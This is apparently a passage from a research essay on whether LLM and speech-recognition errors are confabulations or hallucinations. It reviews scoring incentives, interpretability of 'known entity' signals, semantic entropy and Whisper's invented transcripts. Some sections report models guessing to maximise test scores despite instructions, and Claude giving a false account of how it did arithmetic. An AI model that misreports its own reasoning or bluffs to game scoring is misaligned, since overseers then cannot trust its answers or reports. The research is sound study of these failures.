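The argument can be repaired by relying on differences in behaviour, though this has a drawback. People who hallucinate typically report something as present here and now, whereas people who confabulate give an account of facts or events, often in reply to a question. The invented dissertation has the form of something remembered, so "confabulation" remains the better of the two words for it. But bluffing would fit the same behaviour, and choosing between bluffing and confabulation requires knowing why the model answers at all and whether anything inside it registers that the answer lacks support.

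### Why models guess

Most tests of LLMs reward guessing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. The effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, and L the number of points that the test deducts for a wrong one. Then

expected score for answering = p − L × (1 − p)

and the expected score for "I don't know" is zero. Answering pays whenever p is greater than L/(1 + L). Suppose a model's best guess at the dissertation title has a 10% chance of being right. With no deduction, the guess is worth 0.1 points on average, and declining is never the better choice. With a deduction of one point, the same guess is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and the model should answer only if its chance exceeds 50%. With a deduction of three points the threshold rises to 75%.

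Kalai and colleagues report results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The usual scoring puts o4-mini slightly ahead. Deducting a point for each error would give o4-mini −51 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.

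Developers who choose by accuracy may therefore reject a change that makes a model more reliable. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple change of this kind on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, and if it then judged its two answers inconsistent, it declined to answer. Errors fell in all four models, but so did accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but with a deduction of one point per error, its average score would have risen from 0.05 to 0.28.

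Another incentive comes from the people who rate answers during post-training. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and developers then train the model towards that preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them, which might also explain why Bard gave way. But this kind of post-training has also reduced how often models repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

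None of this makes the errors inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program could consult a database and a calculator and otherwise reply "I don't know", so it would never invent a dissertation. A small model can also decline sensibly. If it has learned no Māori, it can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little must estimate how likely it is to answer correctly.

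Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in a written exam. This comparison fits poorly with calling the errors confabulations, because a bluffing student has little confidence in the answer and a confabulating patient has too much. Some of their later results fit the patient better. When they included the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in each question, all four models declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors increased. But with penalties equivalent to losing three or nine points per error, every model scored below zero, so it would have done better to decline every question. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, but a habit of guessing despite the instructions could produce the same scores.

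### Whether a model registers that it does not know

An LLM represents each token as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched these lists for a sign of whether a model has facts about a person or thing. They asked versions of the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

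They searched the lists with sparse autoencoders, which break each list down into a small number of components chosen from a very large set. Some components were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. In Gemma's smaller version, a "known" component responded to LeBron James and an "unknown" one to Wilson Brown, an invented player. The same components distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of name. The "unknown" components were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

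The researchers then tested whether the components influence the answer, by adding one to the list while the model was running:

new list = old list + α × component

Here α sets the strength. They asked the version of Gemma trained for conversation 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" component made it decline almost every question, while removing that component from the network made it decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals slightly and could also make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama, and the additions were about twice the size of the original list.

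Ferrando and colleagues found the components in a version of Gemma that had not yet had conversational training, so that training seems to have used an existing signal. They also found that the "unknown" component works partly by reducing attention to the name in the parts of the network that normally fetch facts about it and pass them on to the point where the answer begins.

The signal poorly predicts what the model will say about itself. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given name, Gemma leaned towards yes even when it had got everything about that name wrong. In another experiment, the researchers left out refusals and looked for a component that separated right answers from wrong ones before the model had written them. The best component would correctly rank a pair of one right and one wrong answer about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model therefore holds some information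 about a coming error, but not enough to catch every error.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that leads to a refusal is active by default, and a signal for known names switches it off. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" signal, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

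The "known" signal can also misfire without interference, if the name is familiar but the model has no other facts about the person. Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write when asked for one by him, a well-known AI researcher, but declined to answer the same question about a less famous researcher. Anthropic uses "confabulate" for what the model does after its refusal is switched off in error. Such a misfire would also explain the answers about Kalai's dissertation, since his name is familiar in machine learning, though nobody has traced those answers inside the three models.

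The signal seems to track familiarity more than truth. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic, and that manipulating the "known" components still worked on this false fact. Schnider's picture test is a loose parallel, since familiar pictures mislead the patients who act on their confabulations. In both cases, familiarity lets through something that a better check would stop. However, the patient misjudges whether a real memory applies now, while the model may not have the relevant fact at all.

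These findings separate two kinds of LLM error that behaviour alone does not distinguish. If the "known" signal misfires, nothing in this mechanism marks the answer as doubtful, and "confabulation" is a fair word. If the network's internal signal marks the name as unknown and the model answers anyway, the error is more like a bluff. Zhang and colleagues' results point to the second kind, since GPT-4 could identify most of its own false claims when asked about them separately. The findings leave open how researchers can sort errors in practice, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that a signal for familiar names need not imply any wider self-knowledge.

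### False accounts of a model's own reasoning

An LLM can also be wrong about how it reached an answer. Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum, another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training.

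This closely resembles the case of the shopper who praises the quality of a jar she picked because of its position. Both the shopper and the model gave the reason people would expect and left out the process that produced their result. The philosophers' broad sense of confabulation requires no damaged memory, so the model's lack of a personal past does not rule it out. The false statement is also about the speaker's own conduct, as clinical confabulations usually are, whereas the invented dissertation is not. Even Harnad's comparison with Capgras syndrome works better, because the false account now has something to explain. Sincerity remains a problem, since the shopper believes her reason and Anthropic's experiment does not show that Claude believes anything.

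Harder calculations gave less clear examples of confabulation. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead to that answer. Anthropic likens the unsupported claim to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshitting, which is speaking without caring whether one's words are true. Someone who confabulates cares about the truth but is mistaken. But Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short questions, so a missing trace is weak evidence that no calculation took place. The addition example is stronger evidence of confabulation because the researchers found the process that Claude's explanation left out.

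## How researchers test whether an error is a confabulation

Anthropic could show that Claude's account of its own arithmetic was false because its researchers can record what happens inside the model. Companies keep the inner workings of their strongest models private, so outsiders usually have only the answers. But they can repeat a question, in the same words or different ones, and see whether the answer changes. Two research groups, which share a member, have based definitions of confabulation on this kind of test. One looks for wrong answers that change between attempts, and the other looks for errors that persist however the question is reworded.

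### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues define confabulations as claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed, the number that determines which of the probable tokens the software picks. In their example, a model is asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. A model that confabulates sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, a mutated form of a protein that controls cell growth, and sometimes answers the same question with KRAS G12D, a different mutation.

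The definition leaves out errors that a model makes consistently. For example, a model may have learned a common misconception from its training text or may reason badly in a systematic way. Farquhar and colleagues think such errors have different causes and need different treatment, even though they look the same as confabulations to a user who asks only once.

Counting different strings of text would exaggerate how much the answers vary, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore sample ten answers and have a second language model compare them. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The researchers then calculate the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, over the groups instead of the wordings:

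SE(x) = − Σ P(c | x) × ln P(c | x)

Here x is the question, the sum runs over all the meanings c, and P(c | x) is the total probability of the answers with that meaning. If a company does not reveal probabilities, researchers can instead use the share of sampled answers that have each meaning. This simpler version worked about as well in the experiments.

Suppose that six of ten answers are G12C and four are G12D. The semantic entropy is then −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or about 0.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. If all ten answers are G12D, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as if all ten were G12C, so the measure misses an error that the model repeats every time. It also cannot show which answer is right, because a six-to-four split gives 0.67 nats whether the six answers are right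 or wrong.

The grouping step can fail too. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all of them now old, on five collections of questions. Given one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy identified the wrong one 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy over wordings and 70% for asking the model to judge its own answer. They also had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 little-known people, in which 45 of 150 claims were false. Semantic entropy was again better at finding the false claims than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

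These experiments measured how well the method finds wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary errors were a principal kind of error in these models, because a method that can find only arbitrary errors did better than methods that can in principle find any kind. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since nobody separately labelled which wrong answers were arbitrary.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that semantic entropy misses. They had models answer each question 16 times and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. When the answers varied, semantic entropy correctly ranked a wrong answer as less reliable than a right one 82% to 92% of the time. For self-consistent errors, the figure was 36% to 54%, which is about chance or worse. This follows almost automatically from how they selected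 these errors, since answers that all mean the same thing have a semantic entropy of zero.

Tan and colleagues found that larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy can therefore detect a smaller share of the larger models' errors. Misconceptions that are common in training text may explain only some of the self-consistent errors, because different models would presumably learn many of the same misconceptions. The largest Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open.

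### Errors that no rewording corrects

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Yarin Gal and colleagues gave "confabulation" a different meaning. Gal also co-wrote the paper on semantic entropy. Kim and colleagues first separate confident errors from answers such as "I don't know" or "I am not sure but maybe". They count only the confident errors as hallucinations, because readers who see an expression of doubt know to check the answer.

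Other researchers often mix hallucination with uncertainty. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers, of whom 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

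The next step is to find out whether any equivalent way of asking produces the right answer. The researchers prepared 30 paraphrases of each question and checked that they contained no hints. They combined these with several instructions on how to answer and five decoding settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of each token. If a model's answer to the original question is wrong, the question receives one of three labels:

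- It is a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under at least one of the other conditions.
- It is expressed uncertainty if the model never answers correctly but admits doubt at least once.
- It is a confabulation if every answer is wrong and none admits doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The parallel is loose, because the questions that Kim and colleagues used contained no false detail like the name Moses. The term also has little to do with illusions in the psychiatric sense.

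Kim and colleagues applied the rule to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The questions came from SimpleQA and a similar collection, TriviaQA, and the models had to answer them without documents or a web search. In one version of the test, all the instructions asked for a bare answer. In the other, the researchers added an instruction that ended "If uncertain, say: I don't know." With ten paraphrases, the wrong answers divided as follows:

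| Label | Without an invitation to admit doubt | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Most of the confabulations disappeared once the models were allowed to say they did not know. In those cases, the earlier confidence seems to have come from the demand for an answer, which fits the comparison with a student who bluffs in an exam. However, a single admission of doubt under any condition changes the label, so a model might answer confidently nearly every time and still count as having expressed uncertainty.

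The labels depend on how hard the researchers search. Another paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper bound. In practice the labels settle quickly. Those based on ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30 (Cohen's κ of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Kim and colleagues also checked whether the paraphrases gave the answer away, by comparing the probability of the right answer A after a paraphrase V and after the original question Q:

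ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

The difference averaged close to zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so extra information in the paraphrases does not explain why only the semantic illusions were ever corrected.

The researchers then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the same questions. Seven of them rely on signs of uncertainty. On average they corrected 3.9% of the confabulations they detected and 29.5% of the semantic illusions. With the invitation to admit doubt, the figures were 2.2% and 30.4%. Only the methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%.

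Part of this gap follows from the labels. By definition, the model gets a confabulation wrong however the question is asked, so rewording it or changing the decoding can hardly help. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original question, and that the gap also appeared with methods that do not use paraphrases. This is only partly convincing, because the labels still sort questions by how easily the model can produce the right answer. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma was right with 17% of the variants and Llama with 13%. A method that simply reworded the question once would therefore correct roughly that share of typical semantic illusions, and no confabulations. The methods corrected about twice that share of semantic illusions, so the definition does not explain the whole gap, but the unexplained part is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

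Without the invitation, the uncertainty-based methods missed 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions, so confabulations were no harder to detect, possibly because many of them were also arbitrary in Farquhar's sense, with a different wrong answer each time. With the invitation, the methods missed half of the few confabulations that remained. Methods that use the network's internal state detected confabulations better than methods based on hedging in the text. This agrees with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that a network's internal state can contain a sign of ignorance that does not appear in its answer.

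### Where the two definitions conflict

The drug question shows how far the definitions differ. A model that alternates between G12C and G12D confabulates according to Farquhar and colleagues. According to Kim and colleagues, the same model has a semantic illusion if its first answer is G12D, because it can produce the right answer, and no hallucination at all if its first answer is G12C. Other patterns of answers give other combinations:

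| Answers about the drug's target | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| G12D first, then a mixture of G12C and G12D | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Always G12D, however one asks | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Always G12D in one wording, G12C in another | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong target each time, never G12C | Confabulation | Confabulation |

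The definitions agree only in the last row, which matches DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays for Kalai. Those answers have a semantic entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and Kim and colleagues would also call the error a confabulation if no rewording produced the true date or an admission of doubt.

Kim and colleagues write at one point that inconsistency across samples is "exactly what defines" a semantic illusion. This description is close to Farquhar and colleagues' definition of a confabulation. It is looser than the formal rule, which requires that at least one answer be right, not just that the answers differ.

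The studies also treat refusals differently. In their experiment with GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues assigned the maximum entropy if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". They thus treated frequent refusals as a sign that the model was very likely to confabulate, whereas Kim and colleagues put such answers in a separate category. The percentages of "confabulations" from the two studies therefore cannot be compared.

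Despite these differences, both groups suggest the same cause. Kim and colleagues hypothesise that the relevant memory is absent or inaccessible. Farquhar and colleagues write that the errors they detect are "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge". Their explanation fits their own example poorly, since the model gives the right target part of the time. It could still be right if the model has stored only that the drug acts on some common KRAS mutation and picks one at random. It is hard to tell a fact that the model retrieves unreliably from a lucky guess just by repeating the question.

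### Missing facts and facts out of reach

De Boer and colleagues' comparison relies on the premise that LLM errors fill gaps. In the two small models that Kim and colleagues tested, 62% of the errors occurred on questions the model could answer correctly under another condition. If a gap means the model lacks the fact, most of the errors in that study did not fill gaps.

The figure probably includes some luck, because a single right answer is enough. Ten paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings allow 150 attempts at a question. A model that guessed a birthday randomly each time would have about a one-in-three chance of being right at least once. Real answers to paraphrases resemble one another, which lowers the chance, but many questions have far fewer than 365 plausible answers, which raises it. A random guess at which of the five oceans contains the Java Trench would be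 right 20% of the time, more often than the two models were on a typical semantic illusion.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, used a stricter test with three small models. They counted a model as having the knowledge only if it answered correctly in all six attempts, and as lacking it if it never answered correctly. They then changed the text around the questions each model had answered correctly every time, and the models got 4% to 24% of these wrong, depending on the change. Placing several wrong answers to other questions before the real question had the largest effect, but even a request for entirely factual answers caused some errors. Gemma 2 9B had correctly named a solid with five flat faces as a pentahedron, but answered "pentagon" after such a request.

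Adding an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text then corrected between 9% and 51% of these errors, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors on questions where the model lacked the knowledge. Models therefore make errors despite knowledge even under a demanding definition. But Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out questions that a model sometimes gets right, and most of Kim's semantic illusions involve such questions.

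For larger models, the best evidence comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, who tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage up to the answer and having it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of eight answers to either task were correct. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to pass the same threshold on four questions without the passage. Two questions followed the order of the original text and two reversed it. For example, a model might be able to say where the band Oasis played its first show but not which famous band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

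GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but when answering directly they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of those. The failure rate fell to 11% or 12% when the models could write out intermediate reasoning first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, but when answering directly it recalled only 63.3% of those, compared with 84.6% of the stored facts from the most popular pages.

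These results agree with Kim's main finding and extend it to much stronger models, but they differ on the effect of wording. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing and more natural versions, and found no significant effect. Both results can be true if rewording corrects some answers and spoils about as many others, which would leave the average unchanged. Kim and colleagues start from errors and count a single success, so they would see the corrected answers but not the spoiled ones.

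The passage of about 100 words that Calderon and colleagues supplied is also a much stronger cue than a paraphrase. It could help a model work out an answer it had not stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess. Wikipedia also covers relatively prominent facts, which probably appeared many times in the models' training text. When a model gets the birthday of a person rarely mentioned in that text wrong, the more likely explanation is still that it never stored the date.

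The premise that errors fill gaps in the model's knowledge therefore holds for only some errors. Many others occur because the model fails to produce a fact it has stored. This does not rule out the word "confabulation", because gap-filling is only one disputed theory of the human disorder.

### Confabulation as storytelling

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, define confabulation as a "narrative impulse" to turn the available information into a consistent story, which produces plausible fiction when there are too few facts. They consider this potentially useful, for example in creative writing, and object to treating all invented text as a defect. They do not ask models the same question more than once.

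To test the idea, they trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had marked as stories or not. The probability it gives that a text is a story, from 0 to 1, serves as a score for "narrativity". They then compared false and truthful replies in three collections of conversations:

| Collection | Source of the false replies | Mean score, false replies | Mean score, truthful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
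| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and early language models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

False replies scored higher in all three collections, but the difference was smallest in HaluEval, the only one where all the false replies came from a chatbot. The difference there was about a tenth of the usual spread between replies, and the highest-scoring quarter of truthful replies was slightly more story-like than the highest-scoring quarter of false ones. The larger difference in FaithDial comes from text that people wrote. It may also reflect the choice of comparison, since the truthful replies there include generic and uncooperative ones, which rarely contain a story. The evidence that language models tell stories when they err is therefore weak.

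The scores also describe collections of text, so researchers can't use them to tell whether a particular error is a confabulation. "KRAS G12D" is wrong but is not a story. The clinical term also covers errors this short, because Schnider's group counts single wrong words in a memory test as a form of confabulation.

In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) use the word even more loosely, applying "scientific confabulation" to any scientific text that is fluent, plausible and false. They had a language model create 1,001 examples by altering correct answers from a Reddit forum, for instance by replacing "DNA" with "RNA", and human annotators checked the results. The term describes only the finished text here, because the researchers inserted the errors on purpose.

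*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes collecting false answers by asking people questions they cannot answer and having them answer anyway. In an answer about an American retirement account, one person invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals but otherwise used appropriate financial language. The paper calls this provoked confabulation and cites clinical studies of it. But a healthy person who makes up an answer presumably knows it is made up, so the procedure seems to produce bluffs rather than confabulations.

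### Which definition fits which clinical theory

Kim's definition is the closest to the theory that patients fill gaps in their memory, because it selects the questions that a model cannot answer however they are worded. Sui and colleagues also assume gap-filling, and add that the filling takes the form of a story.

The strategic retrieval theory, which attributes confabulation to faulty searching and checking of memory, fits a different group of errors. A model that has stored the right target of sotorasib but sometimes produces the wrong one resembles a patient with this fault. Farquhar and colleagues would call this error a confabulation, but Kim and colleagues would not. The theory also fits Calderon's recall failures, and it fits the benefit of intermediate reasoning if that reasoning works as a more careful search of memory.

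None of the definitions covers theories such as Schnider's account of reality filtering, in which a real memory appears at the wrong time. The nearest equivalent in a language model might be an outdated answer, such as naming a former prime minister as the current one. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that do not change, and Kim and colleagues excluded questions that depend on later events when collecting semantic illusions, so these experiments reveal little about such errors.

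Neither of the tests that rely on repetition fits every patient. Kopelman's patient C named Nixon as president in one interview and Carter in another, which resembles an arbitrary error. Schnider's patient in Berne kept believing he was in Bordeaux, which resembles an error that no rewording corrects. Psychiatrists call both men's statements confabulations because the clinical definition does not depend on whether a statement changes or stays the same.

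Of the measurements in these studies, inviting the speaker to admit doubt comes closest to testing whether the speaker recognises the falsehood. A model that knows it is guessing could accept the invitation, but a patient who is sure of his story would have no reason to. In Kim's experiment, only 4% of the wrong answers remained confabulations after the invitation. The count is strict because one admission of doubt removes an error from the group. It covers only two small models and excludes the semantic illusions, some of which the models may have stated just as firmly.

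## The argument that speech recognition errors are closer to hallucinations

Researchers have to work out what information a chatbot has before they can judge whether it has confabulated. An invented transcript is easier to identify because anyone can play the recording and hear that nobody said the words.

De Boer and colleagues build their second comparison on this difference. A speech recogniser's task is to transcribe the words in an external signal. When Whisper transcribes a sentence that is not in the signal, its transcript resembles the report of a person who hears a voice in an empty room. An LLM that gets a birthday wrong has no such signal to compare its answer with. De Boer and colleagues add that the invented text, like the voices patients hear, can be harmful or repetitive and tends to appear when the signal is weak or degraded. They also note that Whisper, unlike these patients,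 has no experience of sound, no inner speech and no way of processing threats.

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) drew this contrast before the Perspective did, arguing that "confabulation" usually suits LLM errors better. It kept "hallucination" for false perception of an input by software that processes images, recognises speech or translates. Including translation software exposes a weakness in the argument. Such software takes text as input, and a system is not perceptual merely because its output can contradict its input. A speech recogniser differs because its input is sound, which it must interpret before there are any words.

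Most transcription errors do not qualify as hallucinations. Barański and colleagues mention a recogniser that turns "the sky" into "this guy", which they call mishearing. In psychiatric terms, this is closer to an illusion, since the speaker did say something similar. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, use "hallucination" only for fluent, coherent output with no connection to the input.

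The most serious difference that de Boer and colleagues concede is that speech recognisers have no experiences. This matters because a transcript corresponds only to a patient's report of a hallucination, not to the experience itself, and someone who falsely claims to hear voices gives the same report. Calling the resemblance "functional" avoids this objection, but much of the argument then depends on the three likenesses.

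### Invented sentences in recorded interviews

Much of the evidence comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which tested OpenAI's online Whisper service in 2023 on almost 40 hours of English interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Aphasia is a language disorder that follows brain injury, often a stroke, and makes it harder for people to express themselves. The interviewees talked about their lives, described pictures and retold fairy tales. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 from people with aphasia and 7,805 from a comparison group.

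The researchers ran every segment through Whisper twice, in April and May. They looked for pairs of transcripts that differed by several tokens and were longer than the human transcript, then checked these by hand. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts began "Take the bread and add butter", which is a mishearing. The April transcript then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the May transcript added an instruction to dip sticks in egg wash.

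This search found confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4%. It probably missed some, because a sentence that Whisper invented identically both times would not appear as a difference.

The cooking instructions fit the word "confabulation" better than de Boer and colleagues' division suggests. They are wrong and change from one attempt to the next, so they would meet Farquhar and colleagues' definition of a confabulation. They also continue the speaker's topic plausibly. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) describes Whisper as adding text after the end of a recording "as if the transcribed text were a prompt", a description that would also fit an LLM.

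Inventions appeared in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses were responsible. On average, voice-detection software found no speech in 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia and 15% of a segment from the other group. Within each group, pauses made up a slightly larger share of segments with inventions than of those without, at 42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia and 16.2% against 15.4% for the others.

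In the researchers' main statistical model, raising the pause share from 15% to 41% increases the odds of an invention by about 28%. The odds also rise with the number of words, and speakers with aphasia said fewer words per segment (12 on average, against 16), which cancels nearly all of that increase. When the researchers compared segments with similar pauses and speaking speeds, those from people with aphasia still had more inventions, so pauses may contribute but do not explain the gap between the groups.

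OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December, Whisper still invented text in 12 of the 187 segments, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. The improvement is too large to be chance variation between runs, because in the spring Whisper had invented text in 312 of its 374 transcripts of these segments. In a further sample of 250 segments, the December version invented text in one segment where the earlier runs had not.

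### Other companies' recognisers

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. None produced comparable invented text, and the researchers concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. The other services also convert an audio signal into words. If the conclusion were right, de Boer and colleagues' comparison would apply to the design of one product rather than to speech recognition in general.

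But the researchers had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them. Suppose a rival service invents text as often as Whisper did, in 1.4% of segments, but in different ones. On average it would fail on only two or three of the 187, and the chance that it would fail on none is

0.986¹⁸⁷ ≈ 0.07

or 7%. For a service that invents text in 0.5% of segments, the chance is 39%. It is therefore unlikely that all five companies' services were as prone to invention as Whisper, but the result reveals little about any one of them. It would be stronger evidence if the segments were difficult for every recogniser, which nobody has shown.

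Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, shows how misleading such a selection can be. He collected recordings on which Whisper's large-v3 model got stuck repeating itself. The turbo variant got stuck on only 17.2% of them, which makes it look much safer. But on a general test in 58 languages, turbo got stuck on 4.7% of recordings and large-v3 on 0.9%.

Later tests that did not select for Whisper's failures found invented text in other systems too. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 speech models, using an LLM to classify their errors. On medical conversations, the LLM found hallucinations in 4.5% of transcripts by Whisper large-v3, 27.4% by the large version of SeamlessM4T and 22.8% by Qwen2-Audio. These rates are not comparable with Koenecke and colleagues' 1.4%, because the 2025 paper's definition also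 covers false sentences that replace what the speaker said. The classification is also fairly rough. The LLM agreed with a human judge in 60% of cases, while two human judges agreed with each other in 71%.

*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which concerns whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper, reports a simpler test on recordings of noise, for which the correct transcript is empty. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the recordings, and FunASR for 29.3%. The training data may explain some of the variation between systems. Frieske and Shi trained recognisers on transcripts they had deliberately mismatched with the audio, and found that the mismatch affected the kinds of error they made. Inventing text is therefore a wider problem in speech recognition, but some systems do it far more than others.

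### Whether the invented text is threatening

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts with inventions to be harmful. News-Medical's summary runs together the three categories behind this figure, which cover very different kinds of text:

| Category | Share of the 312 transcripts | What it covers | Example of invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 19% | Physical violence or death, sexual innuendo, stereotypes | A boy with an umbrella "killed a number of people" |
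| Inaccurate associations | 13% | Invented names, places, relationships or illnesses | "That's my daughter" |
| False authority | 8% | The language of video presenters, thanks to viewers, links to websites | "Thank you for watching!" |

The shares add up to 40% because some transcripts belong to more than one category. All of these inventions can do harm, for instance if a false diagnosis enters a medical record. But only the violent category has much in common with hostile voices. That category contains about 59 transcripts, or roughly one in 440 of those from the two runs.

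Violent text is also not necessarily threatening. None of the six examples that Koenecke and colleagues print from this category threatens the speaker or the reader. Most continue a story about somebody else, such as the boy with the umbrella, and one is a remark about homeless men. Hostile voices, however, typically address the person who hears them. *The speaker behind the voice* cites figures of 84% for commanding voices, 77% for critical ones and 70% for abusive ones. In *The phenomenology of auditory verbal hallucinations in bipolar disorder*, 71.4% of participants heard voices that mainly addressed them as "you". These are percentages of people rather than utterances, so one can't compare them directly with the shares of transcripts. Still, the published examples of invented text that address an audience are mostly polite, like "Thank you for watching!"

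Barański and colleagues found an exception, an output that insults and threatens the listener in obscene language, and they warn that such text could be catastrophic in real use. Their list of the most common outputs contains nothing like it.

Hostility is not a general feature of hallucinations. Baumeister, Sedgwick and colleagues (2017), in *Auditory verbal hallucinations and continuum models of psychosis*, reviewed 36 studies of people who hear voices without distress or a need for treatment. All 14 studies that compared the content of voices found it less negative in these people than in patients. Many of these studies drew on the same group of Dutch participants, so the results are not all independent. In one sample, 71% had never heard a voice say anything negative.

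The loudness and location of the voices, however, usually did not differ between the groups. Harmful content thus helps distinguish patients from healthy people who hallucinate, but it does not distinguish hallucinations from other errors. Even if the text Whisper invents were as hostile as patients' voices, that would not be a good reason to call it a hallucination.

### Loops and stock phrases

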